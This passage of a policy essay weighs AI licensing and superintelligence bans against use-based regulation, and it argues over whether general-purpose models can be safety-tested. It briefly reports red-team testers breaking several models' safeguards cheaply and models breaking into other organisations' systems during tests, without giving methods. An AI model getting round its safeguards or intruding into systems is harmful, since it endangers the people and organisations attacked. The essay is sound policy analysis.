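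The list of precursor traits is meant to give the authorities time to act before anyone builds superintelligence. A law that covered only superintelligence itself would apply once somebody had built it, when enforcement might be too late. But the earlier the warning sign a law prohibits, the more likely it is that a system already on sale has it. Reason, a libertarian magazine, makes this objection in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026).

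Supporters could reply that a bill that also pauses advanced development is meant to affect today's leading companies. That is consistent, but it makes the proposal much broader than its title suggests. A business would have to read the list of traits to find out whether it could keep using a chatbot, because the word "superintelligence" would be little help.

A ban would also require testing. An agency would have to find out whether a system had a prohibited trait, even if it no longer had to decide whether such a system was safe enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan's warning about capability triggers applies even more strongly to a ban, because a developer that discovered a prohibited trait in its own model would have found evidence of a violation. The law would need to require outside testing or protect companies that reported what they found.

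In November Casar said a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would restrict how companies do research, so inspectors could examine their research practices without having to measure a model's intelligence. But developers are already trying to automate much of that research. An engineer who asks a model to fix a bug in the training software is using AI to build better AI, and so is a company that leaves thousands of AI agents to design its next model. To prohibit only the second, lawmakers would have to specify how much of the work people must still do themselves.

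## The argument for regulating uses instead of models

Many opponents of licences and bans think lawmakers should leave the building of models alone and regulate what people do with them. They give five main reasons:

- Harm depends on context, so nobody can judge a model safe by itself.
- The maker of a general tool cannot guarantee how people will use it.
- Models are easy to copy, so a licence restrains only law-abiding developers.
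- Licensing gives more power to the largest companies.
- Existing laws already cover much of the harm.

Some supporters of regulating uses instead of models want binding duties on sensitive uses, like the EU's rules for hiring software. Others mainly want the authorities to enforce existing laws. A good reason for opposing licences can support either position, or neither.

### Whether a model can be safe by itself

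The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known version of the argument from context in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Suppose a criminal asks a chatbot for an email telling an employee that a deadline is close and that she should open the attachment. They point out that the email looks like any other office email. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model never sees. A developer could reliably prevent such emails only by making the model refuse to write emails at all.

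Supporters of regulating uses argue that most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask concern synthetic biology in general, so a model that could never help a bioterrorist would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering. They therefore want most defences placed where attacks arrive. For example, email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message.

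Narayanan and Kapoor apply this argument mainly to misuse and think it is weaker for problems such as accidents and bias. They also accept a few exceptions, including sexual images of children, which are harmful in any context. They first listed nonconsensual intimate images of adults as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether someone has consented. Many developers still block all nudity, because this harms users much less than blocking email would.

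Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the product or its use, and that blanket statements ruling out either kind are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that training models to refuse requests has some use, so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest.

A stronger reply is that showing a model is dangerous can be easier than showing it is safe. The phishing example shows that nobody can certify a model as harmless without knowing its use. But a regulator who learns that a model can break into well-defended networks has reason to worry about its general release, even without knowing who will use it. Narayanan and Kapoor partly allow for this, since they want outside testers to give early warning if models become able to automate a complex cyberattack.

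In 2024, some researchers considered the added risk from open models low in finding software vulnerabilities. Two years later, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from the public because of its hacking ability. This was the kind of warning the researchers had wanted, and Anthropic had to decide whether to release the model before knowing how each customer would use it.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) applies the argument from context to AI agents. A regulator testing an agent before release would have to anticipate every task, setting and tool, including tools that did not exist yet. The commentary recommends continuous evaluation in real use and compares this to how governments regulate driving and medicine. However, drivers and doctors need licences before they start, so the comparison supports continued checks after approval but is a poor argument for having no approval.

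### Why rules for general-purpose models can be shallow

In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain why a legislature may struggle to write a useful rule for a general-purpose model. They begin with AI built for one task, such as hiring, credit scoring or tenant screening. These tools all help somebody make a decision about a person, so they raise similar concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability, and one set of duties can cover them all.

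A general-purpose model has no function common to all its uses. One customer uses it to write children's stories, which must suit their age group. A lawyer uses it to draft documents and must watch for invented citations and protect clients' secrets. A programmer may get code with security holes. A rule that has to fit all three cannot deal with the specific concerns of any one. The features these uses share are mostly technical, such as the model's size and the computing used to train it, which are easy to measure but reveal little about any one harm. Wang and colleagues conclude that the resulting rules are often "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

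The rules can also cover the wrong systems. A computing threshold might miss a small model that spreads misinformation and catch a large one that simulates the climate. The legal problems that general-purpose AI raises, such as copyright, defamation and biological weapons, also belong to separate fields of law with their own experts. A single AI law could leave those experts out.

This criticism is fair when a rule is little more than a threshold. It is less fair to the EU's chapter on general-purpose models, where the crude threshold only helps identify which developers have the heavier duties, such as reporting serious incidents. But Wang and colleagues still have a point, because an evaluator has to choose which dangers to look for. For example, a useful test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack is partly about a use.

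### What Wang and colleagues recommend

The paper's main recommendation is to base rules on what AI systems do and what results from it. It warns that rules tied to a technique encourage people to switch techniques. For example, EU law on genetically modified crops targeted plants altered with recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers turned to radiation and chemicals that cause random mutations. These methods fell outside the law but could also produce commercially desirable traits. According to the paper, the resulting crops may carry comparable or greater risks.

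They would allow rules based on technical properties as a last resort, under three conditions:

- Rules that ignore the technology are impossible or impractical for the risk in question.
- The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
- The benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

Nuclear safety is one of their examples, because punishing the operator can't undo a meltdown. Requiring image generators to filter out non-consensual intimate images is another possible example. More importantly, they put catastrophic risks from general-purpose AI in the same category, writing that concern about dangerous uses that are hard to anticipate calls for preventive rules specific to the technology. They are therefore arguing for making use-based rules the normal approach, not for abolishing model-level rules.

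They also recommend looking beyond AI at the whole "risk chain", the steps between somebody's intention and the harm. To make a biological weapon, a person needs an idea, genetic data, a live organism made from that data, and the means to grow, test and spread it. Each step requires knowledge, money, equipment or materials, and existing laws often rely on these obstacles. For example, governments can screen orders for biological materials or license researchers who work with dangerous agents.

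A regulator would first identify the obstacles at each step, then work out which of them the existing rules depend on, and finally find out whether AI weakens those. AI might combine several steps into one, find a recipe that uses uncontrolled materials, or save time and money. A law that relies on control of laboratories and materials may still work when a chatbot can explain the science, but one that relies on keeping methods secret may not.

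Regulating uses is most promising for harms that require physical materials. It offers less protection against cyberattacks, because the attacker needs no laboratory and the main obstacles are skill and time, which a capable model can supply.

Wang and colleagues do not excuse the companies at the start of the chain. They note that these companies are few, have great market power, and keep control over the systems they release.

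### What the maker of a general tool can control

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who runs the company Answer.AI, sent comments on California's SB 1047 to the bill's authors in April 2024. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (Howard, 2024), he compares a model to a word processor or a web browser, whose creator cannot ensure that nobody uses it for harm. If the law made creators liable anyway, he argues, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to make such tools.

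Howard had gone further a year earlier in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), where he describes models as mathematical functions that turn some numbers into others. They can do nothing until somebody connects them to a system that acts, so in his view "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity".

Andrew Ng, founder of the online education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a more everyday example: fake product reviews, which the US Federal Trade Commission banned in 2024. Ng's *Regulate AI Applications, Not Technology* (2024) praises the agency for targeting the reviews instead of the models, since he does not see how a model could tell a real customer who wants help with a review from a spammer. He also supported the DEFIANCE Act, a bill then before Congress that would penalise people who make or share sexual deepfakes without consent, whether they used an AI model or drew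 the picture in Microsoft Paint.

Courts have often taken a similar view. Wang and colleagues note that telephone makers are not liable for crimes arranged by phone, because liability usually depends on whether a harm was foreseeable.

These examples show that a developer cannot guarantee safety, but safety law rarely demands a guarantee. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio defended SB 1047 in Fortune (2024) by comparing it to the regulation of cars, electrical appliances and buildings. A carmaker can't stop a customer from speeding, but it still has to fit working brakes. The version of SB 1047 that California's legislators passed required developers to take reasonable care. Howard's objection may have been fair when he made it, because he was commenting on an earlier draft.

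The comparison with a word processor also fails when a developer runs the model on its own servers, because the developer processes every request, while the maker of a hammer never sees it again. Narayanan and Kapoor think such companies can detect misuse afterwards much more easily than they can build safety into the model, because an account that has made hundreds of requests gives investigators more evidence than a single prompt. They propose that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse, even if the host never misuses AI itself.

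Developers' choices also measurably affect how easily models can be misused. In July 2026, testers attacked the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. They broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but failed to break those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If developers could do nothing about misuse, the results should have been similar.

Howard's argument is strongest when a developer publishes a model's parameters, because the developer then has no control over the model and users can retrain it to remove the safeguards. But this loss of control is also the best reason to examine the model before publication.

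His claim that development is harmless looks weaker now than it did in 2023. During tests in the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. Testing is a kind of use, but these tests involved no customers, and a rule on how hospitals or employers use AI would not have applied.

*What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) criticizes SB 1047 and urges legislators to regulate systems, meaning finished products, instead of models. Howard later added an update saying that, according to information from a privacy committee in California, the bill's definition of artificial intelligence had been meant to cover systems. He attributed the problems he had found to an error in the definition.

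### Licences and copied models

Anyone who has a model's parameters can copy them at almost no cost. Howard expects that if only a few companies could use the best models freely, others would try to steal them through bribery, blackmail or hacking. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that malicious developers could ignore the licence requirement and train their own models.

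Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments could look for unlicensed training by requiring data centres to report customers who use a lot of computing. But the cost of training a model to a given level of ability keeps falling. Between 2012 and 2019, training an image classifier to the same standard became 44 times cheaper. In 2023 they estimated that a developer could train a language model like Falcon, then one of the best open ones, for less than $1 million, using 384 chips for 60 days. As training became cheaper, governments would have to monitor more and more computers. They think licensing would gain governments a few years at most.

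Computer games and AI training can use the same chips, so Howard imagines that volunteers around the world could link their home computers to train a model together. To stop them, a government would need to monitor private machines.

One reply is that the most advanced models still require enormous computing power. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that governments could stop frontier development without banning published models, because other developers lack the computing power to turn those models into much stronger ones. The author, who posts under a username, works for a company that runs published models and so has an interest in keeping them legal, but also supports the proposed federal ban on superintelligence.

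Both claims can be true, because the cost of a given ability falls while the cost of the best model rises. A licence might therefore delay the spread of a new ability without preventing it. The delay would be of little use unless people used it to prepare. When Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations first, they had time to repair their software before criminals had the same tool. A few years might be enough to fix many security flaws.

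Rules on uses are also harder to enforce when people can copy a model. A fraudster with a downloaded model is no more likely to obey a law against fraud than a law on licences, and the police may never identify them. Rules on uses work best against organisations that are easy to find and have a reputation to protect, such as employers, banks and hospitals, but these are also the organisations most likely to comply with a licence requirement. Criminals who ignore the law are a problem for both approaches, so they are not a reason to prefer either.

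The more relevant difference is timing. A law that punishes fraud can work even if some fraudsters succeed, because their victims can often recover and the courts can deter others. Punishing someone after an engineered pandemic would do little for its victims.

### Who gains from licensing

Howard mainly fears what would happen if licensing succeeded. The public would get a restricted service such as ChatGPT, while a few companies kept the complete models, which he considers far more powerful. If AI became as capable as its developers expect, these companies could become more powerful than governments. He adds that an unelected board deciding who could build such models might be the most powerful group in the world.

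Narayanan and Kapoor describe more immediate problems. If thousands of products depend on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. If all employers screen CVs with the same model, they may all reject an applicant it scores poorly, where once they might have disagreed. A few companies could also decide what chatbots may talk about and influence users' opinions. Once licensed, these companies could dismiss their critics as outsiders who know too little about AI.

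In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) makes the business case for regulating uses, arguing that a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to a complicated law but a start-up cannot. He was writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a technology investment firm that profits when start-ups succeed, so the firm benefits directly from the policy he recommends. This is a reason to look for independent evidence. The other critics partly supply it, since they reached the same conclusion about start-ups and competition two years earlier.

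A high threshold would protect most small companies. Accountable AI's *SB 1047* points out that many of the bill's opponents ignored that it covered only models costing at least $100 million, a large sum even in Silicon Valley. The newsletter also raises the concern that the bill would discourage companies like Meta from publishing their best models, which small firms build on. An article in Tech Policy Press predicted that the threshold would not stay high in practice, because spending on training was multiplying every year. According to the article, harmless models would soon cross it, and start-ups would depend on a few companies that charged for access.

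Legislators could raise the threshold as spending grows, though they would have to keep updating it. Licensing also would not be the only cause of the concentration that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. In 2023, when no American developer needed a licence, thousands of products already ran on GPT-3.5 because few companies could afford to train a competing model. A licence requirement would add to the advantage that large companies already have.

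Dario Amodei of Anthropic responded to the charge of regulatory capture in August 2026, after David Sacks accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI" (DMVs are the American offices that issue driving licences). According to Fortune (2026), Amodei said Anthropic tries very hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies, and that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He has an obvious interest in saying this, but his later proposal that developers wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one would mainly delay the leading developers.

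People can also distrust the companies and still want rules for them. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, rejects President Trump's view that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. The risk of regulatory capture is a good argument for independent officials and public standards, but it does not by itself show that the law should ignore models.

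### Which rules affect more people

Supporters of rules on uses often present them as the lighter option. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, disputed this in 2024, citing the EU AI Act as an example of how rules on uses can cover far more than rules on a technology. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, arguing that a government has to check what everyone is doing with AI to regulate uses, while a developer can comply with a rule on models without restricting its customers.

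Dean Ball quoted both of them in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, an essay for his newsletter Hyperdimensional, and said they had confused two approaches. Under use-level regulation, lawmakers write rules for AI in settings such as classrooms, police departments and insurance companies. Under conduct-level regulation, which Ball preferred, the law prohibits fraud or theft whatever tool a person uses, and lawmakers fill gaps when AI makes a new crime possible.

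Ball took his example from OpenAI's demonstration of GPT-4o that day, in which the model judged a researcher's mood through his phone's camera. The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work also applies in schools, so Ball asked whether ChatGPT was now illegal there. A teacher can legally guess from a pupil's face that the pupil is bored, so Ball saw no obvious reason to forbid software from doing the same.

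One possible reason is scale. A teacher glances at a few faces and forgets most of them, but a camera could record every pupil's expressions all day and send the school a weekly report. Lawmakers might reasonably object to the camera but not to the teacher. Ball's approach would let them act on that objection only after they had identified some harmful conduct in the camera's use.

Hammond replied in a comment under the essay that Ball had proved his point, since both agreed that the EU's rules on uses were too broad. He accepted that conduct-level rules would be better, but said they were still broader than rules for a few frontier developers and did not answer the case for using computing thresholds to identify those developers.

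Hammond is right about how many companies each approach would affect. Five to ten American companies build the most advanced models, while New York's hiring law could apply to any employer that fills jobs in the city. Under the AI Act, a haulage firm with forty staff may take on a provider's duties if it sets up a chatbot to score job applicants, whereas no plausible licensing scheme would affect that firm directly.

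But a rule that affects fewer companies is better only if it can do the same job. Testing whether a model can help make a weapon won't protect a warehouse applicant from an unfair ranking, nor will auditing hiring tools prevent a cyberattack. Each side also thinks the other's approach leads to mass surveillance. Mowshowitz expects governments to watch everyone who uses AI, and Howard expects them to watch everyone who owns a powerful computer. Both predictions assume that governments would try to enforce the rules completely, but few laws are completely enforced.

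### What existing law can already reach

Perault argues that American law makes no exception for AI. Governments can already use laws on fraud, civil rights, competition and unfair trading against people who use AI to cause harm. They may need to train prosecutors in the technology and help agencies share information, but he sees no need for new laws on how developers build models. He argues that any new law should respond to a demonstrated risk and do more good than harm.

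Some cases support him. The settlement with iTutorGroup, whose software allegedly rejected older applicants automatically, came from ordinary discrimination law, not New York's law on hiring tools. Another article in Tech Policy Press cites HIPAA, the American medical privacy law, which predates most health AI but has influenced its design. But existing laws can miss new products. HIPAA mainly binds health-care providers, insurers and companies that handle data for them, so it generally does not apply when a person describes their symptoms to an ordinary chatbot.

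Michael Lind made a broader version of the argument in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (September 2026). He prefers existing law, amended where necessary, to both industry self-regulation and a comprehensive AI law. He thinks both alternatives wrongly treat AI as a single technology, when it is a tool with different applications in medicine, commerce and national security. Regulators in each sector already know the harms they are trying to prevent.

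Lind cites two people who rarely agree in support. President Trump wrote that the existing criminal and civil justice system could deal with bad uses of AI. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, wrote that there is "no AI exemption from laws already on the books". But Khan also said that new efforts could and must go ahead alongside the enforcement of existing laws, so she was not arguing that existing laws are enough.

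Her post also complicates the case for leaving developers alone. She said law enforcers can already charge companies and their chief executives for releasing dangerous, unvetted or defective products. If a court treated a model as such a product, existing law would apply to its maker as well as to the person who misused it.

The main weakness of relying on existing law is that somebody usually has to discover the harm first. A rejected applicant may have a good discrimination claim and never find out that software ranked the applications. Duties to give notice, keep records and test for bias exist partly to produce the evidence needed to enforce older laws. New York's experience shows that such duties can fail, but discrimination law would be harder to enforce without them.

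### Alternatives to licences and alternatives to a ban

The main advocates differ in what they reject and what they would put in its place.

| Advocate | Opposes | Prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Howard | Rules on developing models | Binding rules for high-risk uses; disclosure and safety checks when AI is connected to sensitive infrastructure |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Licensing and similar limits on who can build models | Defences outside the model; monitoring standards for anyone who hosts one |
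| Ng | SB 1047 and other rules on general-purpose technology | New laws against particular harmful applications |
| Wang and colleagues | Technical thresholds as the normal approach | Rules based on uses and consequences, with technical rules as a last resort |
| Perault | Rules on developing models | Enforcement of existing law, with narrow additions |
| Lind | Industry self-regulation and a comprehensive AI law | Existing law, modified where necessary |

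Howard comes closest to proposing rules on uses instead of a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI). He asks whether the threat of human extinction would justify regulating development and answers "Perhaps not", because the resulting concentration of power could destroy society. That reasoning applies to a ban at least as much as to a licence. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2023 essay is mainly about licensing, but they say similar arguments lay behind that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, not as a potential superintelligence. Someone who accepts that view has little reason to want a ban.

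Ng's 2024 letter criticises SB 1047, which proposed neither a licence nor a ban. He has not softened his position since. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also considers the warnings a public relations effort meant to shape regulation, as he told a Senate forum in 2023. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a meeting hosted by King Charles that lawmakers should regulate products (Stanciuc, 2026, *Regulate the products*). Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train models, so it would lose customers under a limit on training.

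Someone can oppose a ban without supporting rules on uses. Gary Marcus thinks the Sanders and Casar bill goes too far. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he still wants the AI agency he asked the Senate for in 2023, and he says a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years.

Del Schlangen's article in Reason objects that the bill would punish people for what their systems could do, not for harm the systems had done. The complaint about the bill's breadth is reasonable, since it prohibits any system with even one of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. But many ordinary laws, such as those against drunk driving, apply before anyone is hurt. So do the AI Act's duties for hiring tools, which require a provider to test its product before any applicant is harmed. Anyone who fully accepts the principle behind this objection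 would have to reject intended-purpose regulation along with the ban.

Ball has changed his position the most. In May 2024 he wanted the law to focus on conduct, although he accepted that developers of very large models should report to the government. By 2025 he and Ramakrishnan were arguing for separate regulation of frontier AI companies, and in 2026 he proposed government-certified auditors for them. He still opposes licensing but no longer relies on general laws about conduct to deal with the most capable models.

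## The argument that only systems with a defined purpose can be tested for safety

Most opponents of licensing want companies to stay free to build general-purpose models, but the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres think companies should stop trying to build AGI. One of their reasons, given in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), is that engineers cannot properly test a system for safety unless somebody has defined what it is for.

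TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, seven overlapping movements that Gebru and Torres say drive the race to build AGI. Much of their paper traces these movements to eugenics. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether the label is informative, and *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) warns that sceptics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating a varied set of ideas as one. A reader can reject this history and still accept the argument about testing.

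### Systems without a defined job

In the paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, Gebru and Torres contrast AGI with systems that have specific applications. They write that engineers can evaluate such systems by standard methods, but that "undefined systems like 'AGI' cannot be appropriately tested for safety". They extend the criticism to products already on sale. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) quotes them as saying that the pursuit of AGI has produced systems that are "unscoped and thus unsafe". They urge researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead, with stated tasks and limits.

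Developers do not agree on what AGI would be. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* collects four definitions from the paper. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Peter Voss, who says he helped coin the term, means a computer that matches an educated person's cognitive abilities but not their physical ones. A tester might have to include physical work such as plumbing under OpenAI's definition but could ignore it under Voss's.

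Gebru and Torres's main example is Galactica, a language model that Meta released in 2022. According to Globaia, Meta advertised it as able to summarise academic papers, solve maths problems "and more". Meta withdrew the public demo after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects such as crushed glass. The episode is better evidence that Meta tested too little than that testing was impossible. Nobody can write a test for "and more", but Meta could have tested how well Galactica summarised papers, and a few days of hostile questioning before the launch would probably have exposed the nonsense.

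### Testing within stated limits

The argument draws on engineering practice in industries where failures can kill people, such as nuclear power and defence. Engineers in these industries write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) notes that such a case concerns operation "in a given context". Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up*, say that every safety case should describe the conditions in which the system will operate.

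Gebru and Torres draw on Heidy Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), which applies this practice to AI. Khlaaf wrote it at the security firm Trail of Bits and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute. She borrows the term "operational design domain" from automated driving, where it means the conditions in which a vehicle is designed to operate properly. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in snow, so its developer has to specify the conditions the car is designed for.

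For AI in general, Khlaaf's description of the operating conditions covers the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, the groups that discrimination law protects, and the assets at stake. Assessors use these categories to list hazards, including ones that arise when the categories interact. They rate each hazard by severity and likelihood, propose changes, and rate it again, repeating the process until no unacceptable risk remains.

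Khlaaf also separates safety from alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human values and goals. In her view, alignment is a requirement about what the system should do, while safety concerns the harm it may cause even when it does that. For example, a camera system that identifies every worker who joins a protest might work as its buyer intended, but a safety assessment would still have to count the harm to the workers.

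### A speech recogniser for hospital notes

Suppose a firm wants to sell software that types up doctors' dictated notes in Glasgow hospitals. It first states the operating conditions: English, one speaker at a time, a desk microphone, a closed consulting room, and a doctor who reads each note before signing it. From these conditions, the firm can tell that it needs to record doctors who grew up in Glasgow and doctors who trained in Lagos or Chennai, all dictating drug names and doses.

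The firm then lists hazards. On Khlaaf's scale, severity runs from 1 (which includes death) to 4 (no lasting harm), and frequency from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Part of the list might look like this.

| Hazard | First rating | What the firm changes | New rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software types "fifty" when the doctor said "fifteen", and a patient gets the wrong dose | 1C | The doctor must confirm every dose separately | 1E |
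| The software makes more errors with accents that are rare in its training data, so those doctors' patients get worse notes | 2B | The firm collects more recordings and tests each accent group separately | 2D |
| Noise from the corridor makes the software drop a sentence | 3B | The software stops and warns the doctor above a set noise level | 3D |

Before testing, the firm decides what result counts as a pass. It might require the software to get 999 of every 1,000 dictated doses right for each accent group, since a good average could hide a bad result for one group. If the software passes, a hospital knows fairly precisely what the firm has shown and for which speakers.

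An ambulance service might then ask to buy the same software. Ambulances have sirens and several people talking at once, and a paramedic may have no time to read the note. The firm would have to treat this use as unsupported until it had described the new conditions, listed their hazards and repeated the tests.

Even when the purpose is narrow, the frequency ratings in the table are partly guesses, and Khlaaf calls estimating failure probabilities for AI an open problem. Engineers can measure how often a valve sticks. With machine learning, they design how a model learns but not what it learns, and many techniques for checking ordinary software don't work on the result. The stated conditions give the firm something definite to test, but the software could still fail in a way that didn't show up in any of the recordings.

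### Why a general benchmark is not a general test

Developers of general-purpose models might answer that they already test their models with benchmarks covering many subjects. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, explain why a high score may mean less than it seems to. The title refers to a children's book in which the puppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum has a room for carrots and another for things found on a wall, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

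They argue that general benchmarks have a similar problem. GLUE, a set of tests for "general language understanding", started with 30 proposed tasks from an informal survey of researchers. Its creators narrowed these to eight or nine, partly for practical reasons such as licensing, and did not derive them from a theory of what understanding a language involves. ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, was supposed to represent the whole world of objects, but 45% of its images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India.

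The argument concerns construct validity, or how well a test measures what its users say it measures. Speech recognition and machine translation are practical tasks with a clear scope, so a researcher can check whether a test resembles the job. There is no specific job to compare with a test of "language understanding." Average scores add to the problem because the same percentage can mean different things for different uses. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but that someone deciding whether to eat a wild mushroom would want at least 99%.

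The paper's argument is narrower than Gebru and Torres's use of it might suggest. It discusses claims of general ability in vision or language and sets AGI aside. Its two main examples are old, and developers now use many harder tests. But the newer tests still leave a gap between scores and performance in use. Computer Weekly quotes the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as saying that benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk".

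### What a strict rule would do to general-purpose products

If a law accepted the argument in full, a regulator could never certify a product without a defined purpose. The regulator would have to reject the office chatbot sold for writing, research and analysis without testing it, because no test could match that description. Most licensing proposals exempt smaller models and let a developer win approval with good enough evidence. A strict purpose rule would be harsher because it would allow neither.

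Khlaaf makes a weaker claim than this. She compares AI with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle. She says that the number of possible applications has made it "intractable" to evaluate the risks of general models as a whole, but she proposes assessing the risks of each intended use separately. The chatbot's maker could assess it for drafting emails and translating safety notices, sell it for those tasks, and add others later.

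The EU's high-risk rules already contain part of this idea. The "conditions of use" in a provider's stated purpose come close to an operational design domain, and Stettinger's *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems* proposes using such domains to show compliance. The Act also limits the problem by requiring these assessments only for high-risk uses. A chatbot company that wanted to serve every use in Annex III would have to do many assessments, though a finite number.

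A defender of general products could point out that spreadsheets have no defined purpose either. Hospitals have used them to calculate doses, and nobody thinks Microsoft should have to list every calculation in advance. But a spreadsheet carries out operations that its user specifies, so an engineer can check that it adds correctly without knowing whether the numbers are doses or rents. A chatbot's answer to a question about a rash has no similar specification, so the tester has to know what the answer is for.

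Some people who take AGI seriously also worry about untestable systems. In *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and Bengio argue that governance should address the prospect of AI systems that nobody can safely test. Bengio takes the possibility of extremely capable AI seriously, whereas Gebru and Torres think talk of existential risk helps companies avoid responsibility for harms they have already caused.

### What these critics asked the EU to do

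Although Gebru favors systems with a narrow purpose, she and others asked the EU for rules on models as well as rules on uses. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute published a policy brief she helped lead, *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”*. It argues that general-purpose models need regulation "in addition to" models for specific uses, and that the rules should cover the whole product cycle, starting with data collection.

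The brief responded to the gap in the Commission's draft and to the Council's opt-out for developers who excluded high-risk uses. Sarah Myers West, who also led it, told NBC Washington that the draft's exemption would have covered many kinds of AI that were "not tooled for a particular purpose", not only products like ChatGPT.

The brief gives two main reasons for regulating the developer. First, some faults are in the model before anyone chooses a use for it. A model may have memorised phone numbers, addresses and medical documents, or learned to produce hate speech, and it carries these faults into a poetry app as well as a hiring tool. Second, the developer is usually the only company that can inspect the training data. The brief compares a disclaimer about high-risk uses to a privacy notice, which a company can point to even though few people learn anything from it.

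The claim that these harms "can only be addressed" in the model is too strong, because a company that builds a product can filter out phone numbers before a user sees them. But each company would have to discover the problem and build its own filter, and some would not, whereas the model's developer could reduce the problem for all of them at once.

According to the Mozilla Foundation, 57 people and institutions signed the brief in addition to its leaders, who came from AI Now, Mozilla, Hugging Face, Gebru's institute DAIR and other organisations. The signatories disagree about much else. They include Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued against licensing the same year, and Markus Anderljung, lead author of the paper that argued for it that summer. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which warns of human extinction from AI, also signed. Torres, Khlaaf and Raji are not on the list.

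So many people could agree on the brief partly because it calls for neither a licence nor a ban. It recommends "rigorous diligence, validation, and scrutiny" before release, with standardised documentation as one step, and warns legislators against writing particular benchmarks into law. That position is milder than the one Gebru took with Torres a year later. Requiring developers to evaluate a general model would have little point if testing it could reveal nothing useful. The two positions are compatible if testing can find particular faults, such as memorised addresses, without showing that the model is safe for every use.

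The brief also shows that a system's scope depends on more than the name of its task. It endorses the Council's definition of general-purpose AI, which includes speech recognition, a task that Raji and colleagues treat as tightly scoped. Alex Hanna worked on both documents. A speech service that any company can rent for call centres, courtrooms or police interviews is general in the brief's sense, but the Glasgow software is not, because its maker has specified the speakers and the room.

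### Testing a sample and watching the rest

One reply to Gebru and Torres is that a developer can judge a model from a sample of requests, as an examiner judges a student from a few questions, without testing every task. Raji and colleagues partly support this. They object to treating one score as a measure of general ability, but they recommend studying broad abilities through audits, systematic collections of test cases, deliberate attempts to cause failures, and analysis of errors group by group.

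How much a sample proves depends on where it comes from. Suppose a company picks 3,000 of its chatbot's requests at random and finds no dangerous answers. It could then say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one in 1,000 such requests gets a dangerous answer. A chatbot that handles ten million requests a day could still give up to 10,000 dangerous answers daily. The company also cannot draw this sample before launch, when it has no customers, and the estimate becomes unreliable once people start asking for different things. The Glasgow firm, by contrast, can record dictation in real consulting rooms before it sells any copies.

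General models perform unevenly, which weakens the case for testing them on only a sample of tasks, because success at one task doesn't reliably predict success at another. Inside Privacy, summarising the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, says performance varies between tasks and declines in unfamiliar languages and cultural contexts. A developer that tested mostly in English could easily overestimate how well its model would advise somebody in Amharic.

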